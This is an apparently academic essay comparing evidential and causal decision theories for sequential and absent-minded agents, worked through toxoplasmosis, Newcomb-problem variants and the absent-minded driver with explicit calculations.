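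The endless case cannot always be defined as the limit of longer and longer finite ones, because the limit may not exist. Suppose a kitten arrives every day, symptoms never show, and the policy is to pet on odd days and abstain on even days. With the earlier probabilities, the probability of infection is 0.8 given agreement with the policy up to an odd day and 0.5 given agreement up to an even day. It therefore alternates forever and has no limit.

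Even with a finite lifetime, the agent's belief today depends on how far ahead it plans. Each planned day of restraint multiplies the odds in favour of health by four, so an agent that plans ten such days begins the first morning with about a one-in-a-million probability of being infected.

Meulemans and colleagues leave policy-evidential theory out of their framework because it is hard to formalise for agents that plan over an infinite horizon, as theirs do. They add that it has little connection to current predictive models. These models estimate what comes next from what has already happened, and SAEDT uses the same kind of probability.

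### Sequential toxoplasmosis

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference between their two evidential theories with another version of the toxoplasmosis problem. The agent first decides whether to see a doctor. The visit reduces its utility by 4 and rules out illness. Without the visit, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected agent meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill straight away, which reduces its utility by 10. An agent that meets a kitten can pet it to gain 1 in utility, and afterwards falls ill if it is infected.

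Half of all agents have the parasite, and infected and healthy agents are equally likely to skip the doctor. As before, infected agents pet with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 agents that skip the doctor and behave as the model expects,

- 400 fall ill without meeting a kitten
- 100 infected agents meet a kitten, and 80 of them pet it
- 500 healthy agents meet a kitten, and 100 of them pet it

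The calculation starts from the last step, where the theories agree. Of the 180 agents that pet, 80 have the parasite. Of the 420 that abstain, 20 have it. An agent that has met a kitten therefore compares

- pet: 1 − 10 × 80/180 = −31/9, or about −3.4
- do not pet: −10 × 20/420 = −10/21, or about −0.5

It leaves the kitten alone. The remaining question is whether to see the doctor, given that the agent would not pet a kitten.

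An SAEDT agent conditions only on skipping the doctor when it predicts the first percept. It expects to fall ill at once with probability 400/1,000 and to meet a kitten with probability 600/1,000. Skipping is worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.3

The visit is worth −4, so the agent sees the doctor.

An SPEDT agent also conditions on agreement at the second step. Of the 600 agents that meet a kitten, 420 abstain as the policy prescribes. The 400 that have already fallen ill have nothing left to decide, but the formal model has them take a second action anyway, and gives the action that the policy prescribes a probability of 1/2. This leaves 200 of them in agreement. The probability of falling ill at once is now 200/620 = 10/31, and the probability of meeting a kitten is 21/31. Skipping is worth

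10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31, or about −3.5

and the agent stays away from the doctor. (The appendix of the paper prints the first probability as 20/31 when it derives it, but then uses 10/31. Its closing explanation also has the agent relying on the fact that it would pet the kitten, where the calculation requires that it would not.)

Leike and Everitt's program confirms these values and adds those for SCDT. An SCDT agent would pet a kitten if it met one. The agent values skipping the doctor at −4.4 and so makes the visit; only SPEDT recommends skipping.

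Everitt and colleagues say the result comes from what the agent learns from its own plan. At the start, an SPEDT agent updates on the fact that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. This makes the parasite less likely and seeing the doctor less attractive.

### A second action that means nothing

The explanation is plausible, but it leaves out a detail that the numbers depend on. In the program, Leike and Everitt call the second action of an agent that has already fallen ill "empty" and explain that it serves to bring the history to length two. Its probability of 1/2 is a convention. An empty action also follows the visit to the doctor, but it doesn't affect the values because the visit has only one possible percept.

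To make the case concrete, suppose the agent that has fallen ill sits down in one of several equally comfortable chairs. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the chair the policy prescribes. Everitt and colleagues consider only q = 0.5, but their definition gives a value for any q. Of the 400 agents that fall ill at once, 400q now agree with the policy, while the numbers for agents that meet a kitten stay the same. The total number in agreement is 420 + 400q, and 20 + 400q of these are ill. Skipping the doctor is worth

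−10 × (20 + 400q) / (420 + 400q) = −(2q + 0.1) / (0.21 + 0.2q)

At q = 0.5 this is −110/31, as before. It falls below −4 once q exceeds about 0.617, so SPEDT then recommends the doctor, like the other theories. At q = 0.7 it equals SAEDT's value of −30/7, because an agent that has met a kitten abstains with probability 420/600 = 0.7. Conditioning on agreement doesn't favour either percept if agreement is equally likely after both.

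The disagreement between SAEDT and SPEDT in this example therefore depends on how the agent tends to choose a chair. If every chair is equally likely, it depends on the number of chairs. Skipping the doctor is worth −5.1 with one chair (where q is 1), −3.5 with two, −2.8 with three and −1.3 with ten. Yet the choice of chair comes after the illness, has no effect on it and is not evidence about who has the parasite.

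An obvious repair is to leave meaningless choices out of the policy and condition only on the choices that matter. This has the same effect as providing a single chair. All 400 agents that fall ill immediately then agree with the policy, along with the 420 that abstain from petting. Of these 820 agents, 420 have the parasite, so the probability of infection is 0.512, up from 0.5 before the agent took the policy into account. The repair removes the dependence on chairs, but it makes a plan not to pet kittens slight evidence of infection.

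### Agreeing with a policy and being disposed to follow it

This odd result comes from the agreement event. Most infected agents never meet a kitten, so they count as agreeing with a policy of leaving kittens alone, even though four in five of them would have petted one. The explanation by Everitt and colleagues concerns what the agent would do if it met a kitten, but the event they condition on concerns only what it does on the path it actually takes.

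An agent that conditions on its disposition instead needs a probability for how it would act in a situation that may not arise. Suppose each agent is disposed from the start either to pet a kitten or to leave it alone, and that among infected agents this disposition is independent of whether a kitten turns up. Then 100 of the 500 infected agents and 400 of the 500 healthy ones are disposed to abstain. Given a disposition to abstain, the probability of infection is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, and skipping the doctor is worth −2, regardless of which chairs the agent sits in later. This supports the recommendation that Everitt and colleagues attribute to SPEDT, by a wider margin than they calculate.

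An agent that skips the doctor and leaves kittens alone loses 10 if it is infected and nothing otherwise, so its value in each case is −10 times its probability of illness:

| How the agent evaluates the policy | Probability of illness | Value of skipping |
|---|---|---|
| SAEDT | 0.429 | −4.29 |
| SPEDT, ten equally likely chairs | 0.130 | −1.30 |
| SPEDT, two equally likely chairs | 0.355 | −3.55 |
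| SPEDT, one chair | 0.512 | −5.12 |
| Conditioning on the disposition | 0.200 | −2.00 |

MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs in which a decision-rule node can represent such a disposition, since it fixes the probability of each decision given what the agent observes. They define updateless EDT, in which the agent conditions on this node and not on its observations. Their definitions cover problems with a single decision, but the idea also applies at the start of this example, when the agent has not yet observed anything.

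The gap between agreement and disposition is even wider in one of their cases, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The predictor has put the million in the second box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose that half of all agents would do so, that nearly everyone who finds the box empty takes both, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 agents, 495 find a full box and take only that one. Another 500 or so find an empty box and take both. Nearly all of these would have taken both even if the second box had been full, but their choices don't show this because they never saw it full.

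All these agents act in line with the policy of taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty. The box is full for slightly less than half of them, so the policy has a conditional value of about 498,000. Conditioning instead on the disposition to take one box on seeing it full gives 990,010, the same value that MacDermott and colleagues give for an agent that has bound itself to do so.

Conditioning on dispositions requires more information than SPEDT does. The environment model of Everitt and colleagues gives the probability of an action after each history, but not the probability that an agent which falls ill today would have petted a kitten. Two models can give every history the same probability and still differ on the second. In the example, the independence assumption supplied the missing probability. In general, the modeller has to add the decision rule to the model and specify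 how it correlates with everything else.

Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* suggests what such a variable could stand for. It takes a policy to be the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, which for an AI system is its original source code. Barnett's theory is causal, since the agent intervenes on its policy, and it treats two policies as different only if they differ on the act now under consideration. An agent deciding whether to see the doctor would therefore not count its plans for kittens as part of the policy it is choosing. An evidential agent that adopted this restriction would lose the evidence that SPEDT is meant to add.

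### Planning improbable actions

An SPEDT agent gives less weight to percepts after which its planned action is improbable, so it might be able to make bad news unlikely by planning an improbable response to it. Everitt and colleagues consider this worry themselves, using rain as the bad news.

Some numbers show how it would work. Suppose that it rains on half of all days, that rain costs the agent 10, and that there is no hidden state to learn about. When it rains, the agent opens its umbrella with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it leaves the umbrella closed and gets soaked, which costs a further 2. On dry days the policy prescribes something that the agent does with probability 0.9. The agent can plan for rain in two ways:

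- open the umbrella: the probability of rain is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5, and the plan is worth −5
- get soaked: the probability of rain is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, and the plan is worth 0.1 × (−12) = −1.2

The second plan looks better in advance, although it has no influence on the weather.

Everitt and colleagues reply that most such plans are not time-consistent. Once it is raining, the probability of rain no longer matters, and opening the umbrella is better by 2. SPEDT requires every prescribed action to be best at the history where the agent takes it, so the plan to get soaked fails this requirement. An agent working backwards decides what it will do in the rain before it considers how likely rain is.

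This reply works when the improbable action is worse than some alternative, but not when it is the best one. If a forgetful agent opens its umbrella on only one rainy day in ten, a plan to open it passes the time-consistency test but still reduces the probability of rain to 0.1, just as the plan to get soaked did. The agent therefore underestimates the risk of rain when it decides whether to go out, even though it didn't choose its response to avoid the bad news.

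The reply also fails when the agent is indifferent. Suppose the ill agent from the earlier example needs a chair and has two equally comfortable ones, which it chooses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Sitting in either is a best action when the time comes. But skipping the doctor is worth about −4.9 if the policy prescribes the likely chair and about −1.3 if it prescribes the unlikely one, so the agent visits the doctor in the first case and stays at home in the second.

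Both policies satisfy the definition of SPEDT, so SPEDT does not determine whether the agent should visit the doctor. An agent that breaks the tie by choosing the policy with the higher value will plan to take the unlikely chair and skip the visit. If it has to make two such choices in a row, it can plan an action of probability 0.1 each time. This raises the value of skipping to about −0.6, close to the −0.5 it would expect if it were certain to meet a kitten.

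In ordinary planning and in SAEDT, it never matters how an agent breaks a tie between its own later actions, because the tied actions contribute the same value to every earlier choice. Under SPEDT it can matter, because the tied actions can contribute different evidence. A strict preference between them removes the ambiguity, but the recommendation then depends on a trivial difference. The agent sees the doctor if the likely chair is more comfortable by a thousandth of a unit, but not if the unlikely chair is more comfortable by the same amount.

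The distortion is possible because the agent's self-model assigns a low probability to what the agent firmly plans to do. If the self-model assigned a probability close to one to whatever the policy prescribes after every history, agreement would be almost certain after each percept. The reweighting would then almost disappear, and SPEDT's values would be close to SAEDT's. But the agent would learn almost nothing about the parasite from its own restraint, since its self-model would predict restraint whether or not the agent was infected.

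## Whether an evidential agent keeps to its plan

An SPEDT agent does not plan to get soaked in the rain, because it foresees that it would open its umbrella when the time came. It also rejects some plans that would serve it well if it kept to them, because it foresees that it would not.

### Choosing once and choosing at every step

A resolute agent compares whole policies at the start, picks the best one and follows it to the end, even if it later comes to think another action better. A sophisticated agent chooses afresh at each step, taking into account what it expects to choose later. The sophisticated approach works by backward induction, and Steele describes it as the orthodox one in *Dynamic Decision Theory*. Economists call a version of it consistent planning, an idea of Robert Strotz's. Siniscalchi (2010) notes in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* that theorists usually interpret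 consistent planning as the solution of a game among one person's successive selves.

Everitt and colleagues build sophisticated choice into their definitions by requiring time consistency. A resolute agent would look only for the policy with the highest value as calculated at the start.

For SAEDT and SCDT, both procedures find a policy of the same value. The weights on the next percepts do not depend on later actions, so a better later choice can only raise the value of the whole policy, as in ordinary planning. SPEDT's weights do depend on later actions, so the policy with the highest value at the start may include an action that the agent will reject when it reaches that step.

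Working backwards also means considering histories that the agent will never reach. Schwarz points out that we must then ask what the agent would do after an earlier choice that may have been irrational, and that it might not choose rationally afterwards. Everitt and colleagues avoid this question by defining the agent's policy so that it takes the best action after every history, however the agent got there.

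### Looking into the box

In one of their examples, Everitt and colleagues add a step to Newcomb's problem. The agent may look into the opaque box before it takes one box or both. The predictor's error rate is still 0.01, and agents look with probability 0.5 whether the box is full or empty. This gives six policies, with the following values:

| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
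| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Do not look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Do not look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

An SAEDT agent that looks expects to find the million with probability 0.5, because the choice to look is no evidence about what the box contains. An SPEDT agent also counts its later action as evidence about what it will see. Of 1,000 agents that look, 500 find the million, and 495 of these take one box. Of the 500 that find nothing, 5 take one box. So 495 of the 500 agents that look and take one box find the million, which makes this policy worth 990,000 under SPEDT. Taking one box without looking is worth the same, and no other policy is worth more.

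However, the agent would not carry out this plan. If it sees a full box, it gets 1,001,000 by taking both boxes and 1,000,000 by taking one. If it sees an empty box, it gets 1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes in either case. Taking both is the only time-consistent choice after looking, which makes looking worth 501,000 under SAEDT and 11,000 under SPEDT. SAEDT and SPEDT agents both prefer to leave the box closed and take only that box. An SCDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so it is indifferent to looking.

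The two evidential theories give the same advice here, but with very different margins. If the agent had to pay to avoid looking, the most it would pay is

- SAEDT: 990,000 − 501,000 = 489,000
- SPEDT: 990,000 − 11,000 = 979,000

At a price of 700,000, an SAEDT agent would look and an SPEDT agent would pay.

Which price is reasonable depends on how often agents that look find the million. According to the model, half of them do, and 99% of those leave the other $1,000 behind. But an agent that follows either evidential theory takes both boxes after looking. If half of these agents find the million, they average $501,000, and SPEDT's price is too high. If the predictor is right about 99% of them, only one in a hundred finds the million, so they average $11,000, and SAEDT's price is too low. A reliable predictor should foresee what such agents do. In a model that reflected this, looking would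 itself be evidence that the box is empty, and an agent that follows SAEDT would also be willing to pay $979,000.

An evidential agent may pay to avoid free information, which seems strange, but causal theories can also advise against learning. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, notes that orthodox CDT, like EDT, may forbid an agent to gather free evidence when gathering it is a sign of something else. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, looking in the box is not a sign of anything. An evidential agent avoids looking because, once it knows what is in the box, taking one box can no longer be good news about the contents.

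### Signing a contract

In another version of the problem, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract before the predictor makes its prediction. The contract obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. This outweighs the extra $1,000, so an agent that has signed takes one box, and the predictor foresees this and fills it. The values are

| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
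| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

An SCDT agent knows that it would take both boxes without the contract, so it compares $700,000 with $501,000 and signs. An evidential agent expects to take one box anyway, so it compares $700,000 with $990,000 and refuses. The SCDT agent would pay up to $499,000 for the contract, while the evidential agent would pay at most $10,000, which is the value of removing the predictor's 1% chance of error.

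That limit depends on the SCDT agent's belief that an unsigned agent finds a full box half the time. An agent that is sure it will take both boxes, and believes the predictor is 99% reliable about agents like itself, should expect only $11,000 without the contract, so it should be willing to pay up to $989,000 for it.

The order of events matters to a causal agent. If the predictor has already acted, signing cannot put money in the box, so under SCDT the agent should not sign.

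### Verdicts and the standard of winning

Everitt and colleagues compare the three theories on the two original problems and three sequential ones, including the toxoplasmosis problem with a doctor:

| Problem | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with precommitment | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Do not look, one box | Do not look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
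| Toxoplasmosis | Do not pet | Do not pet | Pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | See the doctor, do not pet | Skip the doctor, do not pet | See the doctor, pet |

By their standard of winning, each theory fails in at least one of these problems. In Newcomb with looking, they say the winning move is to be indifferent to looking and to take one box. None of the three theories recommends this. An agent that makes this move has to leave $1,000 behind even after seeing what is in the opaque box, which violates the requirement of time consistency.

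Causal decision theorists deny that the richer agent has decided better. They answer, as Eliezer Yudkowsky reports in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Schwarz describes the rewards as better options, since the predictor lets evidential agents choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and leaves causal agents to choose between nothing and $1,000. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, likewise distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He accepts this defence of CDT but constructs a new problem in which, he argues, a sound argument from wealth counts against EDT. Weatherson, in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), puts little weight on such comparisons, because for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other. Weatherson's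 own example is a sequential problem in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

It is harder to attribute an agent's poor outcome to unequal options when the agent seems to create its own bad situation. Schwarz discusses such a case from Dmitri Gallow. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a bill for $100 in the remaining one.

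Let x be the agent's probability that it will keep its box. With the prediction fixed, keeping the box is worth 100x − 100 and swapping is worth 100x − 60. A causal agent therefore swaps, whichever box it took, and loses $60 if the predictor is right. An evidential agent keeps its box and breaks even.

Schwarz answers that the set-up still favours evidential agents. Before anyone chooses, the predictor leaves empty the box it expects an evidential agent to take first, and puts a bill for $100 in the box it expects a causal agent to take first. This is true, but the causal agent foresees that its box will contain a bill and still cannot choose in a way that avoids the loss.

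### Ahmed's argument against causal planners

Arif Ahmed argued in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that CDT is dynamically inconsistent, because an agent who follows it can approve of a plan and later reject the rest of it. One of his examples is Psycho Insurance, the problem with the button and the bet. Another is Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz discusses in this version. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. Before opening the opaque box, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

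| Plan | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on the predictor | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet against | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet against | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the prediction was, the last plan pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third. A causal agent that compares plans with the prediction held fixed therefore prefers to bet against the predictor. But once it has taken its boxes, it is confident that the predictor foresaw its choice, so it bets on the predictor instead. An evidential agent values taking one box and betting on the predictor at $125 from the start, and it still prefers that bet when the time comes to place it.

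Schwarz defends CDT by holding that a causal agent may adopt only a plan that is best given that the agent adopts it. This condition excludes all four plans. In Schwarz's version, the agent can also toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor cannot foresee the result. The plan to toss the coin and bet against the predictor then meets the condition, and its expected payoff is $75. An agent that makes the two choices separately can take one box and bet on the predictor, which also meets the condition at each step and pays $125. This causal agent is therefore better off if it cannot fix both choices in advance. Schwarz explains that the predictor gives worse options to agents that can.

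In his dissertation, *The Logic of Planning*, Rothfus responds to Ahmed's argument with a principle he calls Autonomy. It requires a rational agent to regard its acts as evidence only for what it thinks they bring about. Rothfus proves that causal agents who satisfy Autonomy are dynamically consistent, and shows how to turn a causal agent's violations of Autonomy into inconsistencies.

In the single-choice model, Autonomy amounts to P(s | a) = P(s). EDT and CDT then agree, and both recommend taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Autonomy thus removes the inconsistency by ruling out the beliefs that cause it. Schwarz finds a similar requirement, that an agent's choices be independent of the past, implausible and poorly motivated. Someone who knows that a predictor is reliable has good evidence that the prediction and the choice are connected, and it is hard to see why deliberating should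 require them to ignore that evidence.

### Rothfus's case against evidential planners

Evidential theory can also lead to dynamic inconsistency, as Rothfus showed in *Dynamic Consistency in the Logic of Decision* (2020). He works with Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT, which gives a desirability V to every proposition and not just to actions. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

V(X or Y) = P(X | X or Y) · V(X) + P(Y | X or Y) · V(Y)

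The evidential rule is to choose the proposition with the highest desirability. To apply it to plans, one first has to express each plan as a proposition.

Huttegger and Rothfus (2021) restate the results in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*. They call an agent dynamically consistent if, whenever it finds a plan acceptable, it still finds the rest of the plan acceptable at every later point it can reach by following the plan. Dynamic consistency concerns how the agent ranks all its plans, whereas the time consistency of Everitt and colleagues selects policies that the agent will carry out. An SPEDT agent can satisfy time consistency only by passing over the plan it ranks highest.

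Their first result is favourable to EDT. An evidential agent's own choices never change its ranking of the plans that are still open. If two plans both begin with the action a, the agent already took the evidence from a into account when it first compared them. In the problem with the cure, for example, an evidential agent values petting the kitten and refusing the cure at −7, and petting the kitten and buying the cure at −5, both before and after it pets the kitten. The causal agent that compared whole plans changed its mind after petting the kitten. An evidential agent is therefore dynamically consistent whenever it learns nothing between its choices except what it has done.

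An evidential agent's choices can become inconsistent with its plan when it makes new observations. The simplest way to express a plan is to treat "if I see this, I will do that" as a material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. A plan with two possible observations is then equivalent to "A or B", where A and B are the two ways it can turn out. Suppose a rival plan for the same observations is "C or D". Huttegger and Rothfus explain that an agent can prefer "A or B" even though C is better than A and D is better than B. This may happen if B is better than C, the first plan is strong evidence for B, and the second is strong evidence for C.

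Newcomb with looking has exactly this structure if the agent has to look:

- A: the box is empty and the agent takes one box, worth 0
- B: the box is full and the agent takes one box, worth 1,000,000
- C: the box is empty and the agent takes both, worth 1,000
- D: the box is full and the agent takes both, worth 1,001,000

Before the agent looks, its best plan is to take one box whatever it sees. This plan has desirability 990,000, because by the model's probabilities B is the case for 99% of the agents that act in line with it. Taking both boxes whatever it sees has desirability 11,000, because C is the case for 99% of the agents that do so. The two plans that depend on what the agent sees have desirability 500,500 each. Once the agent looks, it prefers to take both boxes, as it knew in advance it would, because C is better than A by 1,000 if the box is empty and D is better than B by 1,000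 if it is full.

If we read Rothfus's plans as material conditionals, they are the same events that SPEDT conditions on. An agent that finds the box full satisfies "if it is empty, I take one box" without ever facing an empty box. In the same way, an infected agent that never met a kitten counted as leaving kittens alone.

The conflict cannot arise if each observation has the same probability under all plans that begin with the same action. The value of a plan is then an average with fixed weights, so a plan that is best overall must also be best after every observation that has positive probability. This condition fails in Newcomb with looking, where the probability of finding a full box is 0.99 under one plan and 0.01 under another.

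### A different way to read plans

Huttegger and Rothfus reply that an evidential agent should not treat plans as material conditionals. They instead use Richard Bradley's account of indicative conditionals, which concern what is the case if something is in fact true. Their example is a person who is sure of not getting a job at a prestigious law firm. If the firm were to offer the job, it would be worth taking. But if the person actually learns of an offer, the most likely explanation is that the job is not as good as it seemed. The person should therefore plan to decline, because a plan is a guide to what to do on actually receiving the news.

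The account requires two properties. Write α → β for "if α, then β":

- Indicative Property: V(α → β) ≥ V(α → γ) exactly when V(α and β) ≥ V(α and γ).
- Additivity: if exactly one of several conditions must hold, the desirability of a plan that covers them all is the sum of the desirabilities of its separate conditionals.

Together, the Indicative Property and Additivity guarantee dynamic consistency. Suppose a plan is best overall but prescribes an inferior response to one piece of news. By the Indicative Property, the conditional that pairs this news with the better response is more desirable. By Additivity, substituting that conditional into the plan makes the whole plan more desirable, so the original plan was not the best. Neither property is sufficient alone. Huttegger and Rothfus also prove that an agent that violates one direction of the Indicative Property will sometimes reverse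 its ranking of two plans, though not necessarily its choice of the best plan.

An agent that has to look into the box now prefers "if it is full, I take both" to "if it is full, I take one", and likewise if the box is empty. It therefore plans to take both boxes and does so. SAEDT has the same structure, since it multiplies the value of the response to each piece of news by a fixed weight. Both approaches achieve consistency by no longer counting a planned response as evidence about which news will come. The agent keeps to its plan, but if the predictor foresees that plan, the agent usually finds the box empty.

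*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) suggests that the difficulty is not limited to EDT and CDT. Under the assumptions about belief used in the objections to them, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar problem.

### Keeping to a policy chosen at the start

A resolute SPEDT agent would choose a policy by its value at the start and stay with it. In Newcomb with looking, this agent could look and still take one box, whatever it saw. If it costs 700,000 not to look, a sophisticated SPEDT agent pays and expects to be left with 290,000, while the resolute agent looks and expects 990,000. But the resolute agent must take the one box even when it sees that the box is empty.

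DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, doubts that rationality requires an agent to keep to an earlier plan. The argument draws on Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality, according to which a person at different times is not a single decision-maker, so the person's earlier standpoint has no authority over the present one. Huttegger and Rothfus note that even someone who denies that rationality requires dynamic consistency can have practical reasons to want it. An agent that foresees changing its mind may pay to prevent the change, an expense that a dynamically consistent agent avoids.

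Resolute choice also removes the protection against planning improbable actions. In the rain example, a resolute SPEDT agent would plan to get soaked and keep to that plan. It would still rain on half of all days, so the agent would average −6 when it could have averaged −5.

An agent that conditioned on its disposition, instead of on agreement with the policy, would reject the plan to get soaked but not the plan to look and take one box. If the predictor is 99% reliable about agents disposed to take one box whatever they see, that disposition is worth 990,000. A disposition to get soaked leaves the probability of rain at 0.5 and is worth −6.

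An agent that first thinks about the problem after seeing what is in the box has no earlier choice to keep to. To take one box, it would have to follow the policy it would have chosen before looking.

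## Agents that cannot tell their decision points apart

The agents in the earlier examples remember everything they have done and seen, so a policy can prescribe a different action after every history. An agent that forgets must act the same way after all histories it cannot tell apart. Game theorists call a group of such histories an information set. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) defines an agent as having perfect recall if all the histories in each information set contain the same earlier information sets and the same earlier actions by the agent.

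An absent-minded agent can reach the same information set more than once in a single course of events. It then faces the same choice each time without knowing which time it is, and its current choice is evidence of what it chooses the other times.

### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver in a bar is planning her trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If she passes both, she ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when she reaches one she cannot remember whether she has already passed another.

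If she continues with probability p at each junction, independently, her expected utility is

U(p) = (1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing would give her 1, and a driver who could count junctions would get 4. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can beat every deterministic policy only if the agent is absent-minded. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that, in a problem without chance events, absent-mindedness is also the only kind of forgetting that lowers the payoff an agent can achieve.

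The puzzle arises when the driver reaches a junction and reconsiders. Suppose first that she cannot randomise, so she has planned to continue. She now thinks she is equally likely to be at either junction, so exiting seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice the value of her plan. Yet she always knew that she would reach a junction, and her preferences have not changed. If she decides to exit, she should infer that she would have exited at the first junction too, so she must be at the first junction now and should continue.

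A driver who can randomise also wants to revise her plan. She always reaches the first junction and reaches the second with probability p, so she divides her belief between them in the ratio 1 to p. This is generalised thirding, the rule that the probability of being at a decision point is proportional to the expected number of visits to it. With p = 2/3, she is at the first junction with probability 0.6. If she holds this belief fixed and chooses a new p for this junction and any later one, she maximises

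0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

and arrives at p = 1/3. The only plan that she would not revise in this way is p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 in advance.

### Counting the same trip twice

An evidential driver does not hold the 0.6 fixed. Her choice of p is evidence of how she acts at the other junction, so it also affects her belief about where she is. Her value for p is

[1/(1 + p)] · (4p − 3p²) + [p/(1 + p)] · (4 − 3p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p)

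which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.528. By the original measure this policy is worth about 1.275, less than the 4/3 she could have had.

The numerator is twice U(p) because she counts the longer trips twice and the others have a payoff of 0. Over 900 trips with p = 2/3, the driver would on average take the first exit 300 times and get 0, take the second 200 times and get 4, and reach the motel 400 times and get 1. The total is 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. But the evidential driver averages over the 1,500 visits to junctions, and each of the 600 longer trips includes two visits. Her total is therefore 2,400, or 1.6 per visit. Trips that end at the first exit make up a third of all trips but only a fifth of the visits, so she underestimates the risk of exiting and exits too often.

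Her belief about where she is matches the frequencies, since 900 of the 1,500 visits are to the first junction. The error comes from combining this belief with evidential reasoning. An evidential driver already counts what happens at both junctions when she evaluates her present choice, and weighting by visits counts it again.

### Two pairings that recover the plan

Generalised double halving is a different belief rule that removes the double counting. It takes the prior probability of each complete course of events, given that the agent reaches the information set at all, and divides it evenly among the visits in that course. Piccione and Rubinstein also discuss this rule, which they call Z-consistency. For the driver, a short trip has probability 1 − p and contains one visit. A long trip has probability p and contains two visits, which get p/2 each. The driver is therefore at the first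 junction with probability (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

Suppose a course of events z has probability P(z) and utility u(z), and visits the information set n(z) times. An evidential agent that uses halving adds up n(z) terms of P(z)u(z)/n(z), so n(z) cancels. It then divides by the probability of reaching the information set, which its choice there cannot affect. For the driver this restores 4p − 3p², so she continues with probability 2/3.

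A causal driver needs the other belief rule. She considers only her present action and takes as given that she continues with probability p at the other junction, if she gets to act there. With thirding, her values are

- exit: 4p/(1 + p)
- continue: (4 − 2p)/(1 + p)

They are equal at p = 2/3, so she has no reason to change the plan she made in the bar. She gives each visit credit for only one of her two actions, but counting the longer trips twice makes up for this.

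With halving, the causal driver is content only at p = 0.743. The four pairings give

| Decision theory and belief rule | Probability of continuing | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Evidential, halving | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Causal, thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Causal, halving | 0.743 | 1.316 |

These figures depend on how one formulates the theories. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) gets a different solution from each of the four combinations and draws lessons from this about how to formulate CDT and interpret random choice.

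### What the theorems guarantee

For the causal driver with thirding, continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the slope of U(p), so she prefers to continue exactly when a slightly higher p would have been better in advance. At the best p the slope is zero, so she is indifferent between continuing and exiting and has no reason to change her policy. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that every policy that is optimal in advance is acceptable to a causal agent with thirding beliefs.

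The converse is false. Suppose an agent wakes twice, without knowing which waking it is, and presses a left or a right button each time. It gets 2 for pressing right both times, 1 for pressing left both times and 0 otherwise. A causal agent that expects to press left at the other waking should press left now, so always pressing left is acceptable. Pressing right with probability 1/3 is also acceptable, because both buttons are then worth 2/3, even though this is the worst policy. An evidential agent treats each press as evidence of the other and always presses right.

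With halving and a single information set, an evidential agent accepts exactly the policies that are optimal in advance. The guarantee is weaker with several information sets. Suppose a red lamp marks the first waking and a green lamp the second, and the agent still forgets what it pressed. If its choice under one lamp gives no evidence about its choice under the other, it can again settle on pressing left both times.

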